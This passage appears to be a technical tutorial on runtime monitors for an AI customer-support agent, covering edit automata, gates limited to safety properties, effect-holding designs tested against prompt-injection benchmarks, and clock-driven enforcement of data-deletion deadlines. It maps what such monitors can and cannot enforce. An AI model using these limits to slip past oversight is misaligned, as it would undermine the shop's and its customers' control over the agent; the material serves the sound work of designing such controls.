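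Alice asked for deletion on day 4, so the gate refuses new records from day 25 if her record still exists. The rule guarantees that whenever the agent takes on a new customer, no pending deletion request is more than 20 days old. However, if Alice's record is still there on day 26, Bob cannot open an account that day, even though her request has nothing to do with him. A fault in `delete_record` would eventually stop the shop from taking any new customers. The shop could limit the rule to new data about Alice, which would let Bob open an account. But this would put little pressure on the agent to delete her record, since someone who has asked for deletion is unlikely to provide more data.

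Like the stricter rule, this one does not guarantee deletion, since an agent can comply by creating no more records. No other blocking rule can guarantee it either. A halting monitor can only cut a trace short, and a gate that only blocks can only leave calls out, so if the agent never proposes `delete_record(Alice)`, neither can make the deletion happen.

The rule is closer to a penalty. Dougherty and colleagues compare obligations in software with video rentals, where the rental store sets a late fee in advance because it expects some customers to miss the deadline. Hilty and colleagues also count penalties as enforcement in a broader sense. A penalty works only if someone responds to it. If the shop's staff notice on day 25 that the agent has stopped accepting customers, they have until day 34 to delete Alice's record themselves.

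## Monitors that rewrite, hold back or insert actions

The monitors described so far stop the agent or refuse its calls. Some monitors can also hold back a call and carry it out later, or add a call that the agent never proposed. These monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, but they can no longer enforce many of these when the agent needs the result of each call before it can continue.

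### Truncation, suppression, insertion and edit automata

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, describe a monitor as a machine that reads the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that take effect. They compare four kinds:

| Kind | What it can do | Example of a policy it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the program | Never send a message after reading a file |
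| Suppression automaton | Halt the program or drop single actions | Log in only with authentication |
| Insertion automaton | Halt the program or add actions | Show a ticket when riding a cable car |
| Edit automaton | All of these | Pay for everything you take |

A truncation automaton, or halting monitor, cannot enforce the login policy, because in this example an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is acceptable and has the same effect as the authenticated login alone. If the monitor allows the unauthenticated login, the program may stop there and violate the policy, but if it halts the program, it may cut short a run that was about to comply. A suppression automaton can drop the unauthenticated login and let an authenticated one through if one follows.

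In the cable-car example, a passenger may show the ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. An insertion automaton can therefore add the missing step whenever someone boards without having shown a ticket, which a suppression automaton cannot do. But an insertion automaton cannot enforce the login policy, so neither kind is stronger than the other here. If the automaton adds an authenticated login and the program then makes its own, there are two logins, which are not equivalent to one.

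Both examples relax the transparency requirement used so far. The monitor may change a compliant trace if the result is equivalent to the original, and someone has to define which traces are equivalent.

### Holding a payment until it is confirmed

Ray's example of what an edit automaton can add needs only strict transparency. Suppose the support agent also has a `pay` tool, which sends money to a supplier, and a `confirm` tool, which records that the agent has checked the invoices. The shop requires a `confirm` at some point after every `pay`, and one `confirm` may cover several payments. This requirement is a liveness property because a `confirm` can still follow any finite trace.

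An edit automaton can enforce it by holding each payment back until the agent proposes `confirm`:

| Agent proposes | Monitor still holds | What takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| `read_record` | Nothing | `read_record` |
| `pay` | `pay` | Nothing |
| `send_email` | `pay`, `send_email` | Nothing |
| `confirm` | Nothing | `pay`, `send_email`, `confirm` |
| `pay` | `pay` | Nothing |

If the agent never proposes another `confirm`, the last payment never goes out, so the resulting trace complies. The monitor also has to hold the email, because sending it at once would put it before the payment, and the trace would differ from the one the agent proposed.

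Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, reduce an edit automaton to two kinds of step. It looks at its own state and the agent's next proposal, and then does one of the following:

```
insert:    emit one action, and keep the proposal waiting
suppress:  discard the proposal, and emit nothing
```

The automaton accepts an action by emitting a copy and then discarding the original. It halts the agent by discarding every further proposal. It holds an action by discarding the proposal, storing the action in its state and emitting it later. Emitting and discarding both require a proposal, so this automaton can do nothing once the agent stops proposing actions.

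### Infinite renewal

The policies that a monitor can enforce by holding actions back in this way are the *infinite renewal* properties. Using the earlier notation, where *s*[*i*] is the first *i* events of *s*, the definition is:

```
Renewal:   for every infinite trace s,
           s ∈ P  ⇔  s[i] ∈ P for infinitely many i
```

An infinite trace must comply exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. The payment rule meets this condition. In a compliant trace, the agent keeps returning to a point where no payment is waiting for a `confirm`, or stays at such a point forever. In a violating trace, some payment never gets its `confirm`, so no beginning that includes this payment complies.

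Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any infinite renewal property if the empty trace complies and an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace complies. The automaton holds the agent's actions until the trace so far complies, then releases them and starts holding again. If an infinite trace complies, these releases happen infinitely often, so every action eventually takes effect, in the original order. If the trace does not comply, the automaton releases nothing after the last point at which the trace so far complied, so only the longest compliant beginning takes effect.

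Every safety property is also an infinite renewal property, so edit automata can enforce every policy that halting monitors can. Infinite renewal properties also include some liveness properties, such as the payment rule, and some policies that are neither safety nor liveness properties, such as the payment rule combined with requirement A. Under strict transparency, edit automata can enforce almost exactly the infinite renewal properties. The only other policies they can enforce are those where, at some point, only one compliant continuation remains and the monitor can compute it. The monitor can then ignore the agent and carry out that continuation itself.

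Termination, the requirement that a program eventually stops, is a liveness property outside the class. Every finite trace satisfies it and every infinite trace violates it, so a violating trace has infinitely many compliant beginnings. A monitor that holds actions until the trace complies would never hold any, so a program that runs forever would pass through unchanged. The monitor could halt the program after a million steps, but it would also cut short a program that would have stopped on its own one step later.

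### Overlapping customers

Requirement E, which says that the agent must eventually delete every record it collects, looks much like the payment rule. If the shop only ever served one customer at a time, a monitor could enforce it in the same way. But a shop usually has several customers, and their records overlap:

| Event | Records still in the database |
|---|---|
| `collect(1)` | 1 |
| `collect(2)` | 1, 2 |
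| `delete(1)` | 2 |
| `collect(3)` | 2, 3 |
| `delete(2)` | 3 |
| `collect(4)` | 3, 4 |
| `delete(3)` | 4 |

If this continues forever, the agent deletes every record, so the infinite trace satisfies E. But after the first event, the database always contains at least one record. If a finite run that leaves a record undeleted counts as a violation, the empty trace is the only beginning that satisfies E. The definition requires infinitely many such beginnings, so E is not an infinite renewal property. Ligatti and colleagues use the same pattern, with resources that a program opens and closes, to show that general availability is outside the class. The exception for a single remaining continuation does not apply, because the agent always has many ways to comply.

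A buffering monitor would hold `collect(1)` until no deletion is outstanding. Some deletion is always outstanding, so none of the agent's actions would take effect, even though the agent did everything required of it. The monitor would be sound but not transparent. Releasing `collect(1)` early would make it unsound, because the agent might stop before deleting the record.

Even if unfinished runs were excused, E would still fail for the same reason as termination. A run that keeps a record forever would have infinitely many compliant beginnings, so the monitor would let all of it through. The payment rule avoids this problem only because one `confirm` settles all earlier payments. If each `confirm` had to name a particular payment, overlapping payments would put the rule outside the class too.

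There are two ways to make E enforceable, but neither is much use to the shop. One is to assume that every run ends. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, for finite runs, an edit automaton can enforce any decidable policy that the empty trace satisfies. To enforce E, the monitor would hold all of the agent's work until the database contained no customer records, which in a busy shop might not happen for years.

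The other option is to loosen transparency by counting two traces as equivalent if the events for each customer occur in the same order. The monitor could then keep a separate buffer for each customer and release `collect(1)` and `delete(1)` together, regardless of what was still pending for customer 2. This would enforce E, but each record would reach the database only when it was due to be deleted, so the agent could never look up an address in it.

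### What the monitor does with a violating run

When an agent violates the policy, soundness and transparency allow the monitor to produce almost any compliant result. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found that this freedom had caused a mismatch in the work on edit automata.

The main example in that work is a market where a program that takes *n* apples has to pay for *n* apples, in either order. Ligatti and colleagues had drawn an automaton for this policy. If the program takes apples and does not pay immediately, the automaton drops the taking, issues a warning and carries on. Bielova and Massacci tried to prove that it enforces the policy, using the general theorem from the same paper, and failed. They then built the automaton that the theorem's proof prescribes, and compared the two:

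| Program attempts | Output of the drawn automaton | Output of the automaton from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| `pay(1)`, `take(1)` | `take(1)`, `pay(1)` | `pay(1)`, `take(1)` |
| `take(1)`, `browse`, `pay(2)`, `take(2)` | `warn`, `take(2)`, `pay(2)` | Nothing |
| `pay(1)`, `browse`, `pay(2)`, `take(2)`, `browse` | `browse`, `warn` | Nothing |

The two automata produce equivalent outputs on the compliant run but very different outputs on the violating runs. The automaton from the proof can only delay actions, so it can never output `warn`, which the program did not attempt. It outputs the longest compliant beginning of the run, which is empty here. The drawn automaton repairs the run in ways that the theorem does not describe.

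The problem arose partly because the policy was stated only in English. For example, the description does not specify whether a program that has paid for one apple may pay for two more before taking any.

The theorem is still correct, but a proof that a monitor enforces a policy shows little about how useful the monitor is after a violation. Suppose the support agent tries to email Alice's address to a stranger, which requirement A forbids. The automaton from the proof would hold back that email and every later action, including the deletion of Alice's record. The shop would much prefer a monitor that dropped only the email, which would be just as sound and transparent.

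### When the agent needs an answer

Buffering works only if the agent can carry on as though its action had taken effect. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this is often impossible. For example, a monitor cannot hold back an email until it sees what the agent does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Some actions also have a different effect if they happen later, and some need a password or key that the monitor does not have.

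An agent often needs the result of a tool call before it can continue, so holding the call can stall it. If the monitor holds `read_record(Alice)`, the agent has no record to work with. Even the payment rule, under which the monitor holds `pay` until the agent calls `confirm`, can fail. If `pay` returns a reference number that the agent needs to call `confirm`, the agent waits for the number while the monitor waits for `confirm`, and neither can proceed.

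Khoury and Hallé therefore regard infinite renewal as an upper limit on what monitors can enforce. They adapt the definition so that a monitor may hold an action only if it can both prevent the action and perform it later. If no action meets this condition, buffering adds nothing to what the monitor can enforce.

Some programs need an answer after every step, so the monitor has to pass on each action of a compliant run before it sees the next one. Ligatti and colleagues showed earlier that truncation, suppression, insertion and edit automata all enforce exactly the safety properties under this condition, provided that the program might attempt any sequence of actions. They consider the condition the right one for many interactive programs. Once a monitor has changed an action to prevent a violation, it can no longer reproduce a compliant continuation step by step.

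In a later model, the *mandatory-results automata* of Ligatti and Reddy, the monitor must return a result for each action the program attempts. Khoury and Hallé explain that this model separates the program's actions from those of the system it acts on. The monitor can then answer a `pay` call with "payment pending" without sending any money, and the agent can continue only if that answer is enough for its next step.

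### Why a gate can enforce only safety properties

Ray proved the corresponding result for gates around AI agents. The result assumes that effects are irreversible and uses Ray's strict version of transparency, which requires a compliant agent's calls to take effect step by step, without delay.

By Ray's first theorem, a gate can be sound and transparent for a policy only if the policy is a safety property. The converse also holds if the gate can compute whether a finite trace contains a bad prefix. (The theorem assumes that at least one trace satisfies the policy, and that the gate has correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal data?")

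The proof applies the earlier argument from soundness and transparency to each call in turn. Suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy *P* that is not a safety property. Then some trace *x* violates *P* but has no bad prefix, so every finite prefix of *x* has a compliant continuation. Let the agent propose the events of *x* one at a time.

1. Assume that the gate has allowed the first *t* − 1 events of *x*.
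2. Take a compliant trace *z* that begins with the same *t* events as *x*. If the agent were proposing *z*, transparency would require the gate to allow all of it, including event *t*.
3. At event *t*, the gate has the same history and the same proposal whether the agent is following *x* or *z*. It therefore makes the same decision and allows event *t* of *x*.

Repeating this for every *t* shows that the gate allows all of *x*. But *x* violates *P*, so the gate is not sound. Ray extends the argument to gates that make random decisions, which are no more powerful in this respect.

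For the payment rule, the contradiction appears at the first `pay`. If the gate blocks the call, it changes the compliant trace `pay`, `confirm`, but if it allows the call, it cannot reverse the payment when the agent never confirms. Replacing the call also fails, because a call with a different effect would change the compliant trace and one with the same effect would send the same irrevocable payment. Since an edit automaton can enforce this rule, Ray concludes that gates enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata.

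Replacing calls can still make a gate more useful. For example, the shop's gate could remove a home address from an email and send the rest, whereas a gate that can only block calls would have to refuse the whole email.

The proof depends mainly on the ban on waiting. If the effects only had to match the proposals eventually, the gate could hold event *t* whether the agent was following *x* or *z*, and step 2 would fail. Irreversibility matters too, because otherwise the gate could allow a payment and later reverse it. The theorem therefore applies only to tools whose effects are final and whose results the agent needs immediately. It doesn't rule out a monitor that enforces the payment rule on other tools.

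### Designs that delay effects

*Kairos* divides an agent's effects by whether a monitor can hold them. The monitor can make file changes in a private copy, which the agent sees as the real file. It can also hold an outgoing request whose response would only report success, and give the agent a stand-in response. It cannot hold a request if the agent needs the content of the response, so it has to decide on that request at once. By this division, the shop's monitor could hold `share_with_vendor` and `notify_user` but not `read_record`.

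Holding effects can make a monitor much less obstructive. In tests with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads, *Kairos* let the agent complete 85.1% of ordinary tasks. A version that refused everything its written policy could not clear let it complete only 42.7%, and was no better at stopping attacks. The full system also uses a language model to judge the held effects, so the difference is not due to holding them alone.

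Tasks lose more utility as the number of held effects they have to continue past grows. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held effect retained 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more retained 62%. Later steps often depended on effects that had not happened yet. Computing time was minor, at about 2 milliseconds per file operation.

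*Kairos* uses delay to gather evidence about whether an action is part of an attack, not to wait for the agent to fulfil a duty. Its prototype keeps one group of held effects open at a time and settles it by the end of the task, which would be too early for a deletion due in 30 days.

Other designs borrow the idea of a *transaction* from databases, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. Ligatti and colleagues had already compared edit automata with database transactions. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction for agents as a limited sequence of steps that becomes final only if it meets the task's conditions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds a task's external effects and checks the whole sequence before releasing any of them. The paper reports fewer failures involving irreversible effects, with modest delays and few extra requests for approval.

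A transaction would help the shop with requirement F. The monitor could hold `share_with_vendor(courier, Alice)` until the agent also proposes the notice to Alice, then share the data, and send the notice only if the sharing succeeded. This would avoid the false notices that F-before can cause. But the monitor can't guarantee that both calls succeed, because the courier and the notification service are separate systems, and the notification service may fail just after the courier has received the data.

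### Undoing effects

A monitor that cannot delay an effect may be able to reverse it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines delaying and reversing. It holds some effects, including irreversible ones, and releases them when the transaction succeeds. If the transaction fails, it discards the held effects and tries to reverse those that have already happened. Its own overhead is only microseconds per call. It prevents irreversible actions from happening early only if someone has classified them correctly, so if an email tool were marked as reversible, its emails would be sent before the transaction succeeded.

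*POLAR* (2026) explains that, in classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. It describes two agent systems that rely on such sequences. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it sets up a workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions so that a separate agent can undo them.

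Restoring the state does not erase the event from the trace. If the agent pays a supplier and the monitor later gets the money back, the trace contains a `pay` and a `refund` but still violates the rule "a `confirm` follows every `pay`". The shop would have to change the rule to accept either a `confirm` or a `refund`. A monitor could then let payments through immediately and request refunds for any the agent did not confirm, but it would need a deadline for the `confirm` and the ability to act on its own.

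A monitor often cannot undo what an agent has done with personal data. It can restore a record that the agent deleted by mistake if the shop has a backup, but it cannot reverse a disclosure. Once the courier has read Alice's address, the shop can ask the courier to delete it, but the courier may still remember it.

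## Deadlines and the clock

A monitor can hold back, replace and sometimes reverse an agent's actions, but it cannot stop time. Requirement D gives the agent 30 days to delete a record after a request. Although D is a safety property, no monitor that works by blocking actions can enforce it, because blocking cannot keep the deadline from passing.

### A limit in steps and a limit in seconds

Schneider describes the problem using availability rules, which protect people's access to a shared resource. The rule "nobody waits forever" is a liveness property. Schneider takes a stricter rule from earlier work by Gligor and calls it *real-time availability*. This rule sets a maximum waiting time in seconds, which makes it a safety property.

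A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce a deadline set in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops and anyone waiting on it keeps waiting. The monitor can enforce a limit set in execution steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

The shop could rewrite D this way, requiring the agent to delete a record within 100 tool calls of the request. If the record is still there after 100 calls, the monitor halts the agent before call 101, so the agent has not broken the rule. But Alice's record stays in the database. She also can't tell how long she will wait, because a busy agent might make 100 calls in an hour and an idle one might take a year.

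### How to state a deadline

D has bad prefixes only because of its deadline. Henzinger (1991), in *The Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems*, suggests writing such a rule as a promise ("deletion will follow soon") but verifying it with the methods for safety properties, which are often simpler. This helps prove in advance that a program meets its deadlines, but it does not help a monitor prevent an agent that has no such proof from missing one.

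The deadline has to be a definite number. According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some bound" without saying what the bound is. A monitor cannot use an unknown bound because, however long it has waited, the bound might be longer, so there is no bad prefix.

The rule must also state the time limit. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares two monitors on 18 traces of medical evacuation missions. One reported violations at six points in time, and the other, an independent tool called DejaVu, reported five of them. At the sixth, all the required clearances were in place, but the mission had exceeded a time limit known as the golden hour. DejaVu correctly did not report this, because its version of the rule contained no time limit.

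### Controllable and only-observable events

In a 2012 paper and its 2013 journal version, Basin and colleagues refined Schneider's model to account for the clock. They divide events into *controllable* events, which the monitor can prevent, and *only-observable* events, which it can observe but not prevent. Clock ticks are only-observable, and an administrator's decision to give someone a new permission is too, for most monitors. The monitor cannot necessarily make a controllable event happen. Later work calls events the monitor can prevent *suppressable* and those it can cause *causable*.

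Whether an event is controllable or only-observable depends on where the monitor sits. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFence, a monitor that runs inside the Linux operating system. At some points in the system it runs before an operation and can block it, while at others it runs only afterwards. The same kind of event can therefore be controllable in one installation and only-observable in another. The shop's gate controls calls to the agent's five tools, but it can only observe Alice's requests, changes that staff make directly in the database, and the clock.

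Basin and colleagues generalise the definition of safety accordingly. Let *O* be the set of only-observable events, and let *U* be the set of traces that can occur at all. Here, *U* contains the infinite traces in which time never stops, along with their finite beginnings. In the notation used so far, a policy *P* has to meet this condition:

```
∀s ∈ U ( s ∉ P  ⇒  ∃i ( s[i] does not end with an event in O
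                        and  ∀t  s[i]·t ∉ P ∩ U ) )
```

The condition requires every possible trace that violates *P* to have a bad prefix that does not end with an only-observable event. It also covers finite traces, including those that end the moment they violate *P*, so the event that completes a bad prefix must be controllable. If *O* is empty and every trace is possible, the condition is the ordinary definition of safety.

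A policy is enforceable in this model exactly when it meets this condition and the two given earlier, on the empty trace and on decidability. (The theorem assumes that an algorithm can also decide which finite traces are possible.)

### Logging in and delivering, tick by tick

Basin and colleagues apply the condition to the two earlier policies. The first forbids a login for three time units after a failure, and the second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A `tick` marks the end of each time unit. The monitor can only observe `tick` and `fail`, but it can prevent `login`, `request` and `deliver`.

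| Ticks since the failure or request | Login policy: what to do with a `login` | Delivery policy: status if nothing has been delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuse | Can still comply |
| 1 | Refuse | Can still comply |
| 2 | Refuse | Can still comply |
| 3 | Refuse | Can comply only by delivering before the next tick |
| 4 | Allow | Violated |

Only a `login` can complete a violation of the login policy, so the monitor enforces the policy by refusing logins until the fourth tick. It waits for the fourth because three ticks can pass in little more than two time units.

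The delivery policy fails the condition because a tick completes the violation. A transparent monitor has to allow the trace `request`, `tick`, `tick`, `tick` because it complies with the policy. The monitor cannot prevent a fourth tick, and the resulting trace violates the policy, so the monitor is not sound.

Intervening earlier does not help. If the monitor halts the system after the third tick, the system can no longer deliver anything, and the fourth tick still comes. The monitor could prevent late deliveries by refusing every request, but it would then also refuse requests that the system was going to fulfil on time, so it would not be transparent.

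### The same two rules for the support agent

A rule like the login policy would suit the shop. For example, after someone fails an identity check for a customer's account, the agent may not read that customer's record for three days. The gate can refuse `read_record`, so it only needs to observe the failed check and the clock.

D corresponds to the delivery policy. If Alice's record is still there at the end of day 34, the next event, the tick that begins day 35, completes the violation. The gate cannot prevent the tick or Alice's request.

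Requirements A, B, C and F-before meet the condition because the last step of any violation is an email, a use of data or a sharing, which the gate can refuse. F-deadline, which allows three days for the notice, fails as D does. The gate controls both `share_with_vendor` and `notify_user`, but the violation is completed by a clock tick, which the gate cannot refuse.

Galletta builds this distinction into BPFence's policy language. Before a policy goes into use, BPFence checks whether a controllable event, an only-observable event or an expired deadline could cause a violation. It lets a policy block operations or kill processes only if every violation comes from a controllable event. All other policies may only raise an alert. For example, a rule that a program must close each file within five seconds of opening it may only raise an alert, even where BPFence could block both the opening and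 the closing. BPFence's blocking code runs only when an event arrives, so a separate process periodically checks for expired deadlines.

In BPFence, adding one deadline to a policy means the whole policy can only trigger alerts, not block actions. If the shop wrote A and D as a single policy in a language with this limit, its monitor could no longer block emails to unapproved addresses. The shop should therefore write D as a separate policy.

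### Checking a policy before using it

A policy's author would like to know in advance whether a monitor can enforce it. Basin and colleagues determined how hard this question is for several ways of writing policies:

| How the author writes the policy | Difficulty of deciding whether it is enforceable |
|---|---|
| Finite-state automaton | PSPACE-complete |
| Temporal logic without time limits | PSPACE-complete |
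| Temporal logic with time limits | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Pushdown automaton | Undecidable |

A policy is *regular* if a finite-state automaton can express it. A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the policy, but all known algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case. For EXPSPACE-complete problems, the memory can also grow exponentially.

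These are worst cases, and the check is easy if the security automaton is deterministic, meaning that each event leads to at most one next state. The check is then a search for a reachable state that has no transition for some only-observable event. With daily ticks, an automaton for D needs 32 states per customer: one for "no request outstanding" and one for each number of ticks from 0 to 30 since the request. The state for 30 ticks has no transition for another tick, so a blocking monitor cannot enforce D.

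Time limits make the general problem harder because a short formula can describe a huge automaton. If the shop measured D's deadline in seconds, the formula would contain only the number 2,592,000, but the automaton would need a state for each second.

A pushdown automaton is a finite-state automaton with a stack, a memory from which it can read only the most recent item. It can express *context-free* policies, some of which no finite-state automaton can express. For example, a rule might require a system to undo all its actions in reverse order after a failure, before it does anything else. No algorithm can decide for every pushdown automaton whether a monitor can enforce its policy, but people can still settle individual cases. Basin and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce the undo rule if it can prevent failures. If it can only observe them, it can't enforce the rule, because a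 second failure could interrupt the undoing. An agent that has to roll back a failed task could run into the same problem.

In practice, it helps to keep rules like the shop's small and separate. The positive results also assume a finite set of possible events, so they do not directly cover MFOTL formulas about "every user", such as the one for B. For D, the shop can avoid this problem by checking the rule for a single customer, because each customer's deadline is independent of the others. If a policy written as a finite-state automaton or in one of the temporal logics is enforceable, Basin and colleagues can also construct a monitor for it automatically.

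### The missing deletion

At the end of day 34, calling `delete_record(Alice)` before the next tick would still satisfy D. The monitor has the information it needs, including the request date, the deadline and the fact that the record still exists. But blocking can only remove events from a trace, and satisfying D requires adding one.

A monitor can meet some deadlines if it has the power to carry out the required action. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of an agent that runs jobs on rented computers, all of which must stop by a time *d*. Stopping them can take up to *h*, and the monitor checks the situation at intervals of *p*. At time *t*, it lets the jobs continue only if

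```
t + p + h ≤ d
```

and otherwise shuts them down. With a deadline of 18:00, checks every 5 minutes and a shutdown time of up to 10 minutes, the shutdown begins at the first check after 17:45. Refusing to start new jobs would not be enough, because the existing ones could keep running past 18:00. The monitor meets the deadline because it can perform the shutdown itself and starts early enough.

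In control theory, an event is called *forcible* if it can pre-empt the next tick of the clock (Brandin and Wonham, 1994, *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems*). To enforce D, the monitor needs `delete_record` to be forcible, so that it can delete Alice's record before day 35 begins even if the agent never proposes the deletion.

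## Monitors that carry out the duty themselves

A monitor that can call `delete_record` itself can enforce requirement D. It can also ensure that the shop eventually deletes every record, as E requires, but only by deleting some records sooner than E requires.

### What a monitor can prevent and what it can cause

Suppressable events are those the monitor can prevent, and causable events are those it can bring about. For a monitor that can cause events, *only-observable* means that it can do neither. The shop might classify its events like this:

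| Event | Monitor's power |
|---|---|
| `read_record`, `send_email`, `share_with_vendor` | Suppressable |
| `delete_record`, `notify_user` | Causable |
| `consent`, `revoke_consent`, `request_deletion` | Only-observable |

Time is not an event in this classification. In the GDPR paper by Hublet and colleagues, the monitor reads the time from a reference clock.

The classification is partly the shop's choice. A program could easily write `consent(Alice)` into the log, and every use of Alice's data would then comply with B. Basin, Hublet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* that this would defeat the principle of free consent, so the monitor must never be able to cause consent events.

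### SINCE and UNTIL

MFOTL builds its operators for time from a few basic ones. The two that matter most here are:

```
p SINCE q:   q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every point after that
p UNTIL q:   q holds now or will hold later, and p holds at every point before that
```

`ONCE q` is short for `TRUE SINCE q`, and `EVENTUALLY q` is short for `TRUE UNTIL q`. `ALWAYS q` means that `NOT q` never holds from now on. An interval such as `[0,30]` limits how far back or ahead an operator looks. With days as the unit, and leaving out details such as the purpose, three formulas cover four of the shop's requirements:

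```
B and C:  ALWAYS (FORALL user. uses(user) IMPLIES
                    (NOT revokes(user) SINCE consents(user)))
D:        ALWAYS (FORALL user. requests_deletion(user) IMPLIES
                    EVENTUALLY[0,30] deletes(user))
E:        ALWAYS (FORALL user. collects(user) IMPLIES
                    EVENTUALLY deletes(user))
```

The first formula covers both B and C because it requires consent that the user has not since revoked. `FORALL` makes the logic first-order. Without it, the shop would need a separate rule for each customer and a new one at every sign-up.

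### Reacting to events

In their 2022 paper on real-time enforcement, Hublet and colleagues extended the earlier definition of enforceability to monitors that can cause events. Each step of a trace has a time and may contain several events, so the monitor can remove some and add others. A policy is enforceable in this sense if there is an algorithm that accepts or rejects finite traces and meets four conditions:

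- A trace complies with the policy exactly when the algorithm accepts every finite beginning of it.
- The algorithm accepts the empty trace.
- After any trace with only accepted beginnings, the algorithm reaches a decision about every possible next step.
- Whatever that next step is, the monitor can make it acceptable by removing suppressable events from it and adding causable ones.

As in Schneider's theorem, every enforceable policy is a safety property, which here follows from the first condition. Again, not every safety property is enforceable. In the paper's example, a monitor can close doors or keep them closed but can only observe people knocking, so it cannot enforce the safety property "nobody ever knocks". Similarly, the shop's monitor could not enforce "no customer ever revokes consent".

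No algorithm can decide for every MFOTL formula whether a monitor can enforce it, even when the formulas are limited to the form `ALWAYS p`, where `p` depends only on the past and present. The proof assumes at least one only-observable event and at least one suppressable event with two or more arguments. The shop has both kinds of event, including the suppressable `send_email`, which takes an address and a text. Deciding enforceability is then at least as hard as deciding whether a first-order formula is true under every interpretation, which no algorithm can do.

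Hublet and colleagues nevertheless found a simple form in which one can write every enforceable policy of this kind. It describes the violations instead of the compliant traces. Let `s` be any suppressable event, `c` any causable event and `p` any formula. A description of violations `V` is *guarded* if one can build it from these pieces:

```
V  =  FALSE  |  s  |  NOT c  |  V AND p  |  V OR V  |  EXISTS x. V
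```

Every violation then involves a suppressable event that occurs or a causable event that is missing, so the monitor always has an event to remove or add. A policy `ALWAYS p` is enforceable exactly when it is equivalent to `ALWAYS NOT V` for some guarded `V`. A violation of B or C is a use of data without valid consent. The use is suppressable, so the description of the violation is guarded.

This theorem is consistent with the undecidability result. Every enforceable policy has a guarded version, but no algorithm can always tell whether a given formula has one, so someone may have to rewrite the formula by hand.

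The paper's tool, EnfPoly, enforces guarded policies that also meet some further restrictions. Correcting one violation can create another. For example, a rule might require the monitor to notify a customer whenever the agent does not share the customer's address. Blocking the sharing then creates a duty to send the notice. EnfPoly therefore repeats its corrections until no violation remains. The repetition would never end if the monitor kept causing and suppressing the same event, so the method assumes that no event is both causable and suppressable. (EnfPoly relaxes this slightly by fixing one power for each event within a policy.)

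EnfPoly acts only when a step arrives, so it cannot enforce D. If a customer requests deletion on day 10 and nothing else happens until day 50, the monitor's next chance to add a deletion comes ten days after the deadline. It could add the deletion to the step that contains the request, but this would enforce a different rule, "delete at once".

### Acting just before a clock tick

Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), present a monitor called WhyEnf that can also act when no event arrives. It has three modes:

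| When WhyEnf acts | What it can do | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Before a suppressable action | Block the action and cause others | Refuse `read_record(Alice)` after she revokes consent |
| After an action it cannot suppress | Cause other actions | Confirm to Alice that her revocation has arrived |
| Before a clock tick | Cause actions | Delete Alice's record on the last permitted day |

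The paper works through the 30-day rule on a trace with a deletion request at time 10 and no further event until time 50. WhyEnf stores the duty together with the time remaining:

| Day | Duty before the clock ticks | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Delete within 30 days | None |
| 11 | Delete within 29 days | None |
| … | … | None |
| 39 | Delete within 1 day | None |
| 40 | Delete within 0 days | Delete the record |
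| 41 | None outstanding | None |

The command on day 40 adds to the trace a new step containing only the deletion. If the agent had deleted the record on day 20, the duty would have ended then and WhyEnf would have issued no command. WhyEnf is therefore sound and transparent for D. Alice's request came on day 4, so WhyEnf would delete her record at the end of day 34.

### Why "eventually" needs a finite bound

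Before a run, WhyEnf checks whether its powers are sufficient for the policy. It gives a formula the type *causable* if the monitor can make it true, and *suppressable* if the monitor can make it false. The main rules are:

- `NOT p` is causable if `p` is suppressable, and the other way round.
- `p AND q` is causable if both parts are, and suppressable if either part is.
- `p IMPLIES q` is causable if `q` is causable or `p` is suppressable.
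- `EVENTUALLY[0,b] p` is causable if `p` is causable and `b` is finite.
- `ALWAYS p` is causable if `p` is.
- `FORALL x. p` is causable if `p` is, and if every value of `x` for which the monitor must act is a constant in the formula or already appears in the trace.

D passes this check. `deletes(user)` is causable and the upper bound of 30 is finite, so the monitor can make `EVENTUALLY[0,30] deletes(user)` true, which makes the implication true. The condition on `FORALL` also holds, because every customer whose record the monitor has to delete appears in a request.

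E fails at `EVENTUALLY` because there is no deadline. The monitor could postpone the deletion at any moment without violating the rule, but if it always postponed it, it would never delete the record.

The check is conservative by design, so it may reject some policies that a monitor could enforce. It can also show a policy's author which powers the monitor lacks. Suppose a rule requires consent or another legal ground for each use of data, but the monitor cannot block uses. The check would suggest making uses suppressable, or making either consent or the legal ground causable. A person has to judge these suggestions, because making consent causable would satisfy the logic by letting the monitor record consent that nobody gave.

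### Deleting at once or at the last moment

The monitor could delete Alice's record as soon as she asks, or wait until the end of day 34. Deleting at once leaves 30 days to deal with any failure, but it changes runs that would have complied anyway. For example, the agent might have used Alice's address to send a refund first and deleted the record a week later. Waiting until the last moment leaves such runs alone, but a single failure then breaks the rule.

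The deadline also assumes that the whole system is fast enough. Hublet and colleagues require the time between two clock ticks to satisfy

```
tick  >  system time + 2 × communication time + monitor time
```

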